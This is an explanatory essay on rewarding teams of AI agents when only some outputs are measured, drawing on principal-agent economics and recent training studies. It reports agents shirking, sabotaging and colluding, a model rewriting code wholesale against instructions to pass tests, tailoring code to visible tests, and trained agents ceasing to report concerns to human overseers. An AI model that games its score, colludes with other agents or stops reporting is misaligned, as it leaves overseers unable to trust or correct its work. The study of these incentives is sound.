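# Incentive design for teams of AI agents when only some outputs are measurable

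## How teams of AI agents are rewarded, and what the rewards miss

Incentive design is the choice of rules that link what a worker receives to what the worker produces. Economists developed much of its theory from the 1980s onward for employees and contractors. The same questions now arise for teams of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools and messages and divide a job among themselves. The principal is the person or organisation that wants the work done and sets the rewards. The agent is whoever does the work, whether a language model or a human employee. Problems arise because a principal can usually score only part of what it wants. Results that enter the score are called measured outputs, and results that the principal values but the score leaves out are called unmeasured outputs.

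### A present-day team

Most teams have a coordinator that splits up the task and workers that carry out the parts, and many add checkers that inspect the results. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as a small company. A "CEO" agent receives the task, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists, whose job titles and instructions it also writes. All the agents run on the same model weights and differ only in the text in their context. They share files and a message board. Other designs have no hierarchy. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of four identical agents without a leader or roles.

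Teams of AI agents can be very large, and they are expensive. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as a single agent on an equivalent task. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lingming Zhang, 2026) found that, on randomly drawn programming tasks, subagents raised the pass rate on hidden tests by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

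The running example is a smaller team of three agents that produces a change to a company's software. The author writes the code, the tester writes and runs tests, and the reviewer reads the change and either approves it or sends it back. The company's systems compute a score from the number of tests passed and the time taken. The score doesn't measure whether the change opens a security hole, whether another programmer could maintain the code a year later, or whether the agents report honestly what they did and did not check, though the company cares about all three.

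Training produces a similar division of labour. In the software-building tasks of Zarov and colleagues, the share of opening plans built around a build, test and review pipeline rose from 22% to 49% over training. The reward was based on the joint result, with penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, but it had no term for reviewing.

### Three ways an incentive reaches an agent

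A training reward is a number that updates the model's weights. Jha and colleagues let eight separate teams attempt each problem and then compute, for each team,

A = (R − average R) ÷ standard deviation of R,

where R is the team's reward. Suppose that two of the eight teams succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for the successful teams and −0.6 for the others. The training step then makes every token that a successful team wrote somewhat more likely in future, and every token of a failed team less likely. A pointless message from a winning team gets the same push as the message that won. Over many attempts, habits that winners and losers share cancel out, and habits that separate them remain.

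A stated score is a payoff or grade that the agent reads about in its prompt or feedback, with no change to its weights. Many experiments on "incentives" for language models are of this kind, and their results do not carry over to training without further evidence. Zarov and colleagues had copies of their model, saved at various points in training, play a public goods game, in which each player can give part of an endowment to a pool that benefits everyone. Agents gave 81% of their endowment at training step 100 and 31% at step 150. When the game included a stage in which players could punish one another, they gave 94 to 97% at every point tested. The rules of the game thus changed behaviour a great deal without any update to the weights. But the model also behaved very differently under the same rules 50 training steps apart, so such a result describes a model only at the point in training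 when it was tested.

The third channel is selection, which means keeping some agents or outputs and discarding others. The CEO agent in Avalon-M1 can dismiss a specialist at any time, and a common alternative to teamwork is to run eight independent attempts and keep the best. Selection works even if an agent doesn't know the criterion. If the company generates eight versions of a software change and keeps the one that passes the most tests, it gets a high pass rate and whatever level of security that version happens to have. Selection becomes training when the kept outputs are used as training examples. Jha and colleagues tried this on a task in which four agents each hold one private number and one of them must submit all four in sorted order. Teams that learned by imitating successful teams succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 93% for teams trained directly on the shared reward.

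Which of the three a principal controls depends on whether it trains the agents or only rents them. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) described many multi-agent set-ups as elaborate prompting and predicted that this would change. It has begun to change, though the public record is limited. Chenchen Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), with a cutoff in May 2026, found that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, had disclosed training its coordinator by reinforcement learning. The public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did not reveal whether teamwork was a training target. A firm that only rents such a system can use only stated scores and selection.

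### Hidden action, and what effort means for a language model

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent whose aims differ from the principal's, and cannot directly observe some of what the agent does, which is called hidden action. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine whose owner can see the gold but not the digging. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. The chance of a good find is two in three if the worker digs hard and one in three if the worker slacks. Under a fixed wage, the worker gains nothing from extra effort and slacks, so the owner can expect $1,000 before wages. A $100 bonus for a good find is worth about $67 on average to a worker who digs hard and $33 to one who slacks, so digging hard earns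 the worker about $33 more. If that more than makes up for the extra effort, the worker digs hard, and the owner can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

Rauba and colleagues argue that a supervising agent is in the owner's position. It has a limited context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so it cannot hold everything its sub-agents have read. It cannot interpret their weights, and it often sees a sub-agent's explanation without the reasoning that came before. How far this holds depends on the system's design. In *s³*, agents never see one another's reasoning or tool results, whereas in Avalon-M1 any agent can open a teammate's full record. Where records are open, an action stays hidden largely because no other agent reads the record of it. Reading takes tokens and time, and in Avalon-M1 teams with a lead engineer, the CEO agent mostly reads the lead's record,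 inspecting it 25 times as often as those of other specialists.

Language models do not get tired, so effort here means the tokens a model uses for reasoning, the tool calls it makes, how much it checks its own work, and whether a strong or a cheap model does the job. The user controls part of this. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* treats the effort level as a setting to choose, but it also includes advice for turns that end before the work is done. How a model directs its effort can matter more than the amount. On hard tasks, where helper agents brought a larger gain, Lingming Zhang achieved most of that gain with a single agent (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) by adding one sentence that told it to probe a working reference program first.

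Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, put hidden effort into a formula. An agent picks a model and a number of tokens x, and the principal sees only the quality of the output,

quality = M × (1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the most the model can achieve and k is how fast it gets there. The agent receives a share α of the value of that quality and pays c per unit of tokens, so its best choice is x = (1/k) × ln(αMk/c). Take a ceiling of 80% accuracy, k = 1 per thousand tokens, and a cost worth 8 points of accuracy per thousand tokens. With half the value, the agent spends about 1,600 tokens and reaches 64%. With a fifth, it spends about 700 and reaches 40%. At a tenth or less it does not start. The choice of model is hidden too: where the cheap model is worth running at a lower share than the strong one, the agent moves up to the strong one only above some threshold,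 if at all. Payment per token is no remedy, in the view of Sreenivas and Larson, because it rewards padding and leaves the agent free to substitute a cheaper model quietly.

The formula fits an outside service that pays for its own computing. A model inside the principal's own system doesn't, so some designers add a penalty for computing to its reward. Jha and colleagues deduct up to a quarter of a successful team's reward in proportion to the tokens it used, so a team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875 of the full reward. Failed teams earn 0 however many tokens they used, because penalizing them for tokens would reward a struggling team for quitting early. Rauba and colleagues base much of their argument on evidence that models sometimes pursue covert goals. Hidden action can do damage even without such goals, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward,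 including producing work that only looks complete.

### One rule with two weights

A simple rule covers most of the ways to reward a member of a team:

r = a × own measured output + b × teammate's measured output.

The weight a is the reward strength on the agent's own work, meaning how much its reward rises when its measured output rises by one unit. A team reward sets a = b, so both members receive the same amount. An individual reward sets b = 0. A relative reward, such as a ranking, sets b below 0.

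Suppose the author agent earns 8 points for tests passed and the tester agent earns 6 points for finishing the test run on time. The author can either help or hinder the tester. Helping lowers the author's score by 1 point and raises the tester's by 2. Hindering lowers the author's score by half a point and the tester's by 2.

| Reward | a | b | Author's reward | Change if the author helps | Change if the author obstructs |
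|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | +0.5 | −1.25 |
| Individual | 1 | 0 | 8 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Relative | 1 | −0.5 | 5 | −2 | +0.5 |

Helping raises the pair's total by a point, but of these three rules, only the team reward leaves the author better off for helping. Only the relative reward rewards obstruction. Jha and colleagues saw the effect of b = 0 in trained models. On the number-sharing task, the success rate was 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, compared with 93% under the shared reward, and many agents eventually stopped sending their number. On a second task, a maze that any agent could solve alone, agents did about equally well under both rewards.

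Intermediate weights are common. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares training rules, including one that adds a reward for the agent's own role, such as for whether its code runs, to the team reward. This makes a larger than b, with both positive. The rule with weights a and b is still a simplification. In *s³*, the whole team succeeds if any one member does, so the team reward is not a sum of separate outputs. Avalon-M1 does sum all its agents' rewards, but it does not estimate how much each agent contributed.

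Three kinds of misconduct follow from the weights and from hidden action. Shirking is doing less than the principal wants because the agent's reward barely depends on its own contribution. For example, a reviewer skims a change and approves it because a careful reading would hardly affect the team's score. Economists call this free-riding when the shirker benefits from the others' work. Sabotage is lowering a teammate's result, by active harm or by withholding help, as when a tester ranked against the author withholds the log that shows which line fails. Collusion is a joint departure from the principal's rules that raises the agents' rewards, and it doesn't require communication. For example, the tester writes only tests that the author's code already passes, the reviewer approves the change without scrutiny, and all three score well.

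### Outside the score

The reward r leaves out both security and honest reporting, whatever the values of a and b. Zarov and colleagues have direct evidence on reporting. Their training never rewarded reports to human overseers, and they tested saved copies of the model in staged scenarios. The agents kept refusing to do harm. None took control from a human committee in 300 runs, and at least 99% declined to sign a doctored safety report. Their reporting was less stable. In the takeover scenario, agents filed a concern with an independent inspector in every run at step 50, but from step 100 onward they did so or petitioned the committee in at most 7% of runs. In a scenario about a collective cyberattack, the share of runs in which agents reported to the evaluations team fell from 77% to zero. In the doctored-report scenario, the share of engineers who alerted the regulator dropped from 68%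 to below 40% and then recovered to 53%, a net change that was not statistically significant.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that the declines occurred because reporting earned no reward, but they have not yet trained a comparison model that is rewarded for reporting, so the cause remains uncertain. A principal who watched only the model's average score on 16 held-out benchmarks would have seen steady improvement, from 46.3% to 51.8% over the full 200 steps of training.

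## Deciding how heavily to reward the measurable part

A company that scores its author agent on passed tests must decide how much each pass should count. A heavier reward draws more effort into passing tests, but may divert some of it from security, which is not rewarded. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) derived the reward strength that best balances these two effects. One of their examples was a dispute over paying schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in standardised tests.

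### Two tasks and one score

The agent chooses an effort t1 on a task that the score covers and an effort t2 on a task that it leaves out. For the author agent, these are the work on passing tests and the work on security. The model has four parts:

- B is the value of the work to the principal. B1 and B2 are the values of one more unit of effort on each task.
- C is the agent's private cost of effort. C11 and C22 are the rates at which the marginal cost of each effort rises as the agent does more of it. C12 is the amount by which one more unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete and negative when they help each other.
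- The score is t1 plus random noise with variance σ².
- The reward is s times the score plus a fixed amount, where s is the reward strength.

The agent also dislikes uncertain pay. Its risk aversion is r (not the reward r from the previous section), and the risk from a reward of strength s lowers the value of its pay by ½·r·s²·σ². The fixed amount only divides the gains between the two sides, so the best s maximises B − C − ½·r·s²·σ².

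The agent works on tests until the marginal cost of doing so equals s. It works on security until the marginal cost there equals zero, because security brings no reward. Now suppose that the principal raises s just enough to get one more unit of effort on tests. That unit raises the marginal cost of security work by C12, so the agent cuts its security work by C12/C22 units to bring the marginal cost back to zero. The principal gains B1 and loses B2·C12/C22. To get the extra unit, it had to raise s by C11 − C12²/C22. Putting these together gives the best strength:

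s* = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) ÷ (1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12²/C22)).

The numerator is the value of a unit of effort on tests minus the value of the security work it displaces. The denominator discounts for risk. It grows with the noise in the score, the agent's dislike of risk, and the size of the reward needed to get any response.

### A worked example

Suppose that the author agent would put one unit of effort into each task without any reward, and that each unit is worth 1 to the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for unpaid effort of this kind, since people often take some pleasure in their work up to a point. Write d1 and d2 for the changes from the unpaid levels, and let the cost of these changes be

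½d1² + ½d2² + 0.6·d1·d2.

Then C11 and C22 are 1, and C12 is 0.6. With no risk term, the best strength is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At any strength s, the agent raises its effort on tests by s/0.64 and lowers its effort on security by 0.6 times as much.

| Strength s | Effort on tests | Effort on security | Change in value | Added cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.31 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
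| 0.4 | 1.625 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 0.44 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.094 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 0.06 | 0.625 | 0.781 | −0.156 |

Setting the strength to 1, the value of a unit of work on tests, nearly wipes out the security work and leaves the two sides worse off than with no reward. Doubling the best strength cancels the whole gain, while halving it loses only a quarter. A principal that is unsure how strongly the tasks compete should therefore err on the low side. Even the best reward on tests alone produces only a fifth of the net gain the company could achieve if it could direct both efforts. It would then raise each by 0.625, for a net gain of 0.625.

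The best strength depends heavily on the value of the unmeasured task. If security is worth 2 per unit, the best strength is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and a strength of 0.4 now loses 0.25. A negative strength would mean fining the agent for passing tests, which would not work in practice because the agent could easily fail them on purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when an agent can freely lower its own score, the best strength may be zero even if the score is perfectly accurate. In this example, the best strength reaches zero when security is worth about 1.67 per unit.

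When the tasks help each other, the result reverses. Suppose that reading the surrounding code carefully helps with both tasks, so that C12 is −0.6. The best reward strength is then 1.6, well above the value of the measured task. Effort on tests rises to 3.5, effort on security rises to 2.5 even though it is unrewarded, and the net gain is 2.

### When flat pay is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom go further with a home remodelling example. A homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time, but cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the contractor can shift attention freely between the measured and unmeasured parts, that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and that the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed price. Under a fixed price, the contractor doesn't care how that work is divided, and so follows the owner's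 wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the contractor to attend only to speed, which makes the job worthless. A fixed price is therefore best, even if the contractor is not averse to risk.

They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely contain incentives for timely completion, although such clauses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can monitor its quality. The result depends on the agent being able to shift attention freely between tasks. In the worked example, the tasks compete only partly, so a small reward displaces only a little security work. Flat pay is a serious option for a reviewer agent if every token it spends on speeding up the build is taken from the search for security holes, and a single hole can make the whole change worthless.

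### Scores that reward the wrong actions

The scores discussed so far omit some outputs but measure the rest fairly. George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) deals with scores that respond to the wrong things. In Baker's model, the agent knows more than the principal about its situation and takes whatever action raises the score in that situation, even when the action adds little value.

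Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out Baker's later version in a simple form. Two actions contribute f1 and f2 per unit to value, and g1 and g2 per unit to the score. Their costs are separate, at half the square of each action. The best strength is

(f1·g1 + f2·g2) ÷ (g1² + g2²),

which equals the length of f divided by the length of g, times the cosine of the angle between them. The ratio of lengths corrects for scale: doubling the points for every test halves the best strength and changes nothing else. The cosine captures alignment, meaning how far the actions that raise the score are also the ones that create value.

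Suppose the author agent can fix the program and can also tailor its code to the tests it can see. Only the fix has value, so f is (1, 0). If both actions raise the score equally, g is (1, 1) and the best strength is 0.5. The net gain is then 0.25, half of what would be possible with a score that only fixing could raise. If tailoring raises the score twice as fast as fixing, the best strength falls to 0.2 and the gain to 0.1. Keeping the strength at 1 would then produce a loss of 1.5.

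Baker's analysis also gives a reason not to choose a score by its correlation with value. In Gibbons's example, a division's earnings and the firm's share price move together over the business cycle, but a bonus on earnings leads managers to ignore long-run work. Similarly, easy software tasks may produce code that is both well tested and secure, and hard tasks code that is neither. Test scores and security would then correlate across tasks, but that wouldn't show that training on test scores makes code more secure.

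### What carries over to language models

Risk aversion mostly does not apply to AI agents. Training of the kind described in the previous section aims at the highest average reward, and a model does not rely on its reward to cover living expenses. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) begins by noting that, even for people, empirical research has given this part of the theory little support.

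The noise term also matters much less. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions, using different language models as graders. On the medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.45 when trained with the inexpensive grader Gemma 4 26B and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. Across all the tasks, the cheap grader came within about one point of the best grader on average, at an estimated 98.8% lower cost than the reference grading. Very weak graders could still do harm, and accuracy alone did not predict which ones would. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well with the reference graders, yet training with Qwen3 8B as the grader made the model worse. Plesner and colleagues did not establish which errors were responsible. A plausible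 explanation is that random errors average out over thousands of attempts, while a consistent error teaches the model to exploit it. Gibbons likewise concludes from Baker's model that alignment matters more than noise.

Holmstrom and Milgrom observe in a footnote that manipulation of the score can take the place of noise, so the formula's denominator still applies, with a different meaning. Suppose an agent can inflate its score, with effort that rises with the square of the inflation. A stronger reward then leads the agent to waste more effort, and the loss has the same form as the risk term. If each unit of reward strength produces one unit of inflation, the best strength in the worked example drops from 0.4 to about 0.24, and the net gain drops from 0.125 to 0.076. For an AI team, r·σ² is therefore better read as the ease of gaming the score.

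The competition between tasks carries over most directly. An agent has a limited token budget and context window for a job, so tokens it spends rerunning tests can't be used to trace how user input reaches the database. The same limit can make tasks complementary when one reading of the code serves both. C12 therefore depends on the job and has to be measured.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) report direct evidence of displacement in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair faulty programs, using 22,000 examples with human fixes. The prompt told the model to correct the code without rewriting everything. When the training reward depended only on passing tests, the model learned to rewrite programs wholesale despite this instruction. A programmer who has to review such a patch gets little from it, even if it works. To reward the quality that tests didn't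 measure, Damani and colleagues then multiplied the test reward by a second model's estimate of the probability that a human had written the fix. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the test reward alone, and the edits stayed small.

Spillovers can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on answers that a program can check with training on a reward model, which scores answers for overall quality. Models trained on checkable mathematics and web questions won 29.9% and 35.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended answers. A model trained on chat prompts with the reward model won 61.2% and nearly matched the mathematics-trained model on mathematics and code. Using 46 times as many checkable web questions did not close the gap. The reward model may have done better because its scores already reflect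 correctness along with other kinds of quality, whereas the checker measures only correctness.

### How strength works in training

The number of points for a passed test is a poor guide to how strong the incentive is in training. The formula for A in the previous section standardises rewards, so if tests are the only term in the reward, making each test worth ten points instead of one doesn't change A. The principal can weaken the incentive by adding other terms to the reward, stopping training earlier, or deducting reward as the model's outputs drift from those of a reference copy.

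The drift penalty resembles the cost of departing from unpaid effort in the worked example. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) builds a formal principal-agent model with the language model as the agent and a similar penalty limiting its response to the reward. Unlike a worker's effort, which is a real cost that the wage has to cover, a drift penalty is only a number in the training objective. If the company's tokens cost next to nothing, the relevant column in the table is the change in value, which keeps rising up to a strength of 1. The limit then comes from the value of security, which will probably rise above 1 per unit as the last of the security work disappears. Once it passes 1.67 per unit, further training on tests reduces total value.

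The principal can also choose how much effort agents put into unrewarded work by choosing which model to use. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, study a manager who divides a resource between two activities, knows more than the firm about their productivity, and dislikes departing from a preferred split. When one activity is much harder to measure, the firm does best to hire someone who favours that activity more than the firm itself does. The firm can then use the manager's knowledge by strongly rewarding the well-measured activity, without leaving too little of the resource for the other.

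Their formulas illustrate the size of the effect when a test score tracks value perfectly, a security score is pure noise, and all other quantities equal 1. With an unbiased agent, the best reward strengths are 0.33 on tests and 0.17 on security, and security gets less than the firm's own default by a sixth of the resource. The best agent instead starts out preferring to give security more than that default, by a quarter of the resource. The best strengths are then 0.375 and 0.125, and the average split equals the default. If both activities were equally well measured, an unbiased agent would be best.

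A company could apply this by picking a model with a strong habit of checking security and then rewarding it heavily for passing tests. But Chaigneau and colleagues assume the manager's preferences are fixed, and training changes a model's habits. Zarov and colleagues observed a decline in reporting, which shows that good conduct seen at one point in training can fade as rewards for other things continue. The approach looks safer when the incentive is a stated score or selection, since neither changes the model's weights.

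### Distortion as a theorem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that an optimised AI agent will always neglect what its evaluation leaves out, whatever the training method. They start from five axioms. The first four are that quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has a fixed budget of effort. The fifth is that when the agent has several tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and some fraction of the pairs of tools each add another, because one tool's output may be the wrong input for the other. They also assume that quality on each dimension depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns.

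Their agent behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight. On a covered dimension, the weight is λ times the score's weight plus (1 − λ) times the principal's own weight. On an uncovered dimension, only the second part remains. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how far the evaluation, as opposed to goals the agent shares with the principal, drives its behaviour. The distortion index D is the agent's weight divided by the principal's:

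D = λ × (score's weight ÷ principal's weight) + (1 − λ) on covered dimensions,

D = 1 − λ on uncovered ones.

The proof relies on uncovered dimensions always having the lowest index. Suppose the agent spent more on an uncovered dimension than the principal would. Because returns diminish, it would be accepting a lower return there than the principal would. Relative to the principal's weights, the agent values every other dimension at least as much as this one, so it would have to overspend on all of them too and would exceed its budget. The agent must therefore spend no more on uncovered dimensions than the principal would, and ordinarily less.

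Wang and Huang propose calculating D before deployment. The designer lists the dimensions, asks experts how much each one matters, and finds the score's weights from the reward model's gradients or by making small changes to outputs and watching the score. D is useful for finding neglected areas, but Wang and Huang are wrong that the agent over-invests in a dimension when D is above 1. Suppose tests, speed and security are each worth 1 to the principal, λ is 0.5, the budget is 3 units, and quality equals the square root of effort. The principal would spend one unit on each, but the score gives tests a weight of 4 and speed a weight of 1.2.

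| | D | Principal's choice | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 2.5 | 1 | 2.43 |
| Speed | 1.1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Security | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |

Speed loses more than half its effort despite having an index above 1, because tests attract so much more effort. The correct threshold is the budget's marginal value to the agent divided by its marginal value to the principal, which is 1.6 here. The published rule would lead a designer to expect too much attention to speed when it would actually get too little.

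Rewarding tests more heavily draws effort away from security because the token budget is fixed. If the agent could buy unlimited tokens at a constant price, a heavier weight on tests would leave its security work unchanged. Security would still get only a quarter of the ideal effort in this example, but solely because Wang and Huang assume that the agent cares half as much about it as the principal does. The theorem therefore fits a team with a tight token limit better than one that rarely reaches its limit.

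Assuming separate production rules out cases in which work on one task helps with another. Wang and Huang reply that overlap between dimensions weakens the distortion but does not remove it, as long as some uncovered dimension is imperfectly linked to the covered ones. That is reasonable for the uncovered dimensions as a group, but a single one can still end up above the level that the principal would have chosen. For example, if nearly all the work of making code maintainable also helps it pass tests, a strong test reward can push maintainability above that level at the expense of security.

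### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang conclude that gaming gets worse without limit as agents acquire tools. If half of all pairs of tools interact, T tools create at least T + T(T − 1)/4 dimensions of quality. That makes 10 dimensions for 5 tools, 115 for 20 tools and 2,575 for 100. If the company adds one check per tool, its coverage falls from 50% to 17% and then to 4%. To maintain its coverage, the company would need an evaluation budget that grows with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable.

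The fall in coverage follows from the axioms, but the percentage depends on how the analyst counts qualities. Splitting security into ten separate qualities lowers coverage without changing anything the agent does. Wang and Huang accept that the count is subjective but reply that their results need only some dimension to remain uncovered. This defends the basic theorem well but the tool claim only weakly, because that claim is about a ratio. The count also gives a trivial interaction between two tools the same weight as one that could expose customer data.

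One end-to-end check can cover many interactions at once. In Wang and Huang's model, the principal's objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so an agent that maximised a score equal to that sum would make exactly the principal's choices. This counters their argument that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, so that the agent can improve in only one direction and the rest is uncontrolled. A score's usefulness depends on how closely its direction matches that of the principal's objective, which Baker's cosine measures. An end-to-end check that fails whenever any interaction goes wrong may match it better than a hundred narrow checks.

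Wang and Huang also infer severe distortion from low coverage. They assume that distortion rises steadily as coverage falls, but the basic theorem they cite doesn't show this. In their model, an agent that isn't evaluated at all divides its effort exactly as the principal would, because its weights are all reduced by the same factor. The table below shows the loss of value for ten equally important dimensions, with λ at 0.5 and square-root returns as before. In the middle column, the score gives each covered dimension a weight of 1. In the right-hand column, it spreads a total weight of 10 over however many dimensions it covers.

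| Dimensions covered | Loss with a weight of 1 each | Loss with a total weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 0 | 0% | no score |

With constant weights, the loss peaks at about 6% and then shrinks. It grows steadily only when the reward stays at full strength while covering less and less. Training on standardised rewards is probably closer to the right-hand column, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the score's strength however little it covers.

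No experiment has settled how heavily to reward the measurable part. Wang and Huang suggest, as future work, giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring its quality on dimensions outside the evaluation. They also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing reward models, uses a version of their index. It calculates distortion from how well a set of evaluation probes covers each dimension, without using the principal's weights, the score's weights or λ. It multiplies the result by a rule-of-thumb factor based on the number of tools. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, which raises a distortion of 0.2 to the maximum of 1. The output can help identify thinly tested areas, but it gives no basis for setting a reward strength.

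When a company adds tools faster than it adds checks, the test score covers a smaller part of the job. Each time this happens, the company can reduce the score's weight relative to the other terms in the reward, or strengthen the drift penalty. It can do either without measuring any index.

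## What firms found when they paid for measurable work

Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted that rewarded work would crowd out unrewarded work. This is hard to test in a firm because the outputs most at risk are the ones that nobody records. Researchers have therefore measured those outputs secretly or looked for signs of gaming in prices, dates and the files of later investigations.

### Factory workers paid for quantity

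*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports the most direct test. Between 2009 and 2012, the researchers ran experiments at five makers of clocks and electronics in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The 126 workers did simple jobs on their own, such as packing alarm devices or wedging components into clock modules. The factories counted each worker's output but checked at most 5% of the goods for quality and kept no record of who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who examined every unit and traced each defect to a worker. The workers did not know about the inspectors or the experiment.

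After a baseline round, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The bonus added about 40% to base pay.

Output rose 25.6% above the baseline with the bonus and 9.4% with encouragement alone, so the bonus added about 16 percentage points. The share of possible mistakes that workers made was 0.9% in the baseline round, 1.2% with encouragement and 1.6% with the bonus. The difference between the last two figures just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Hong and colleagues' main estimate, a 72% rise in the defect rate, is clearly significant but hard to interpret. It uses logarithms, and a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so they had to add a tiny number to every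 record first. They report that the results do not depend on the size of that number, but a percentage calculated this way gives great weight to hours in which a worker went from no defects to one, so the study is better evidence that quality fell than of how much it fell.

The bonus could still be worthwhile. In the encouragement round, workers made 1.2 mistakes for every 100 steps at which they could go wrong. In the same time, workers in the bonus round completed about 116 such steps and made 1.9 mistakes. The firm therefore gained 16 steps but also 0.7 more mistakes. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, it would lose money only if a mistake cost more than about 25 times the value of a step. A security hole in a company's software could easily cost more than that, though a badly packed clock may not.

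The effect depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. Among hourly workers, the bonus raised output by 29% and defects rose significantly. Among workers already on piece rates (paid per unit), output rose by only 3.7% and defects did not change significantly. In the published version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again find a significant loss of quality only among hourly workers. They suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. In their model, piece-rate workers also give quality less attention than hourly workers do, even before the bonus, so a further bonus has less attention to divert. The result therefore does not show that piece rates protect quality. The factories also chose their own pay systems, so other differences between the factories may have contributed.

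### Deals timed to the commission schedule

The factory bonus left out quality, but a payment schedule can distort behaviour even when the metric is accurate. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a large vendor of business software whose commission rate rose with a salesperson's total sales. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) reports that the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. Salespeople cut prices sharply to close deals in the quarters that paid them best, and Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue.

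Larkin's *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star* gives a typical schedule of this kind that shows why. The sales total restarts each quarter. A $250,000 deal earns a 2% commission, or $5,000, if it is the salesperson's only sale that quarter. The same deal earns 24%, or $60,000, on top of more than $6 million in other sales. Salespeople could also give a 20% discount without asking a manager. If a salesperson offers this discount to move the deal into the better quarter, the commission is 24% of $200,000, or $48,000, which is $43,000 more than the deal would have earned as the only sale. The vendor loses $50,000 on the price and pays the extra $43,000 in commission, for a deal it would have won anyway.

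In an early draft of his study, Larkin reported that 75% of sales occurred on the last day of the quarter, according to Managerial Econ's *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2007). He also estimated that the discounts cost the vendor about as much as it paid in commissions. Neither figure shows whether the commission schedule was a mistake. Larkin estimated the revenue lost through lower prices, but Kwak points out that the high top rates may also have made salespeople work harder. Managers defended the schedule as a way to keep their star performers.

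A threshold can affect timing even when the reward isn't cash. The vendor in Larkin's *Gold Star* paper gave an annual award to the top tenth of its salespeople. Winners got a gold star on their business cards, an email from the chief executive and a short trip worth at most $2,000. Some salespeople near the cutoff had to choose between closing a deal in time for the award and delaying it for a higher commission. Larkin estimates from their choices that they valued the award at about $27,000 on average. Winners gained no measurable advantage in later sales, pay or promotion.

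Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, studied American firms from 1985 to 1992. Manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the firm's fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle, even after accounting for ordinary seasonal patterns. Prices also varied with the fiscal year. The study covers far more firms than Larkin's but has less detail on what individual salespeople did. Sales could have peaked at the end of the year because of discounts, orders brought forward or extra work before the deadline.

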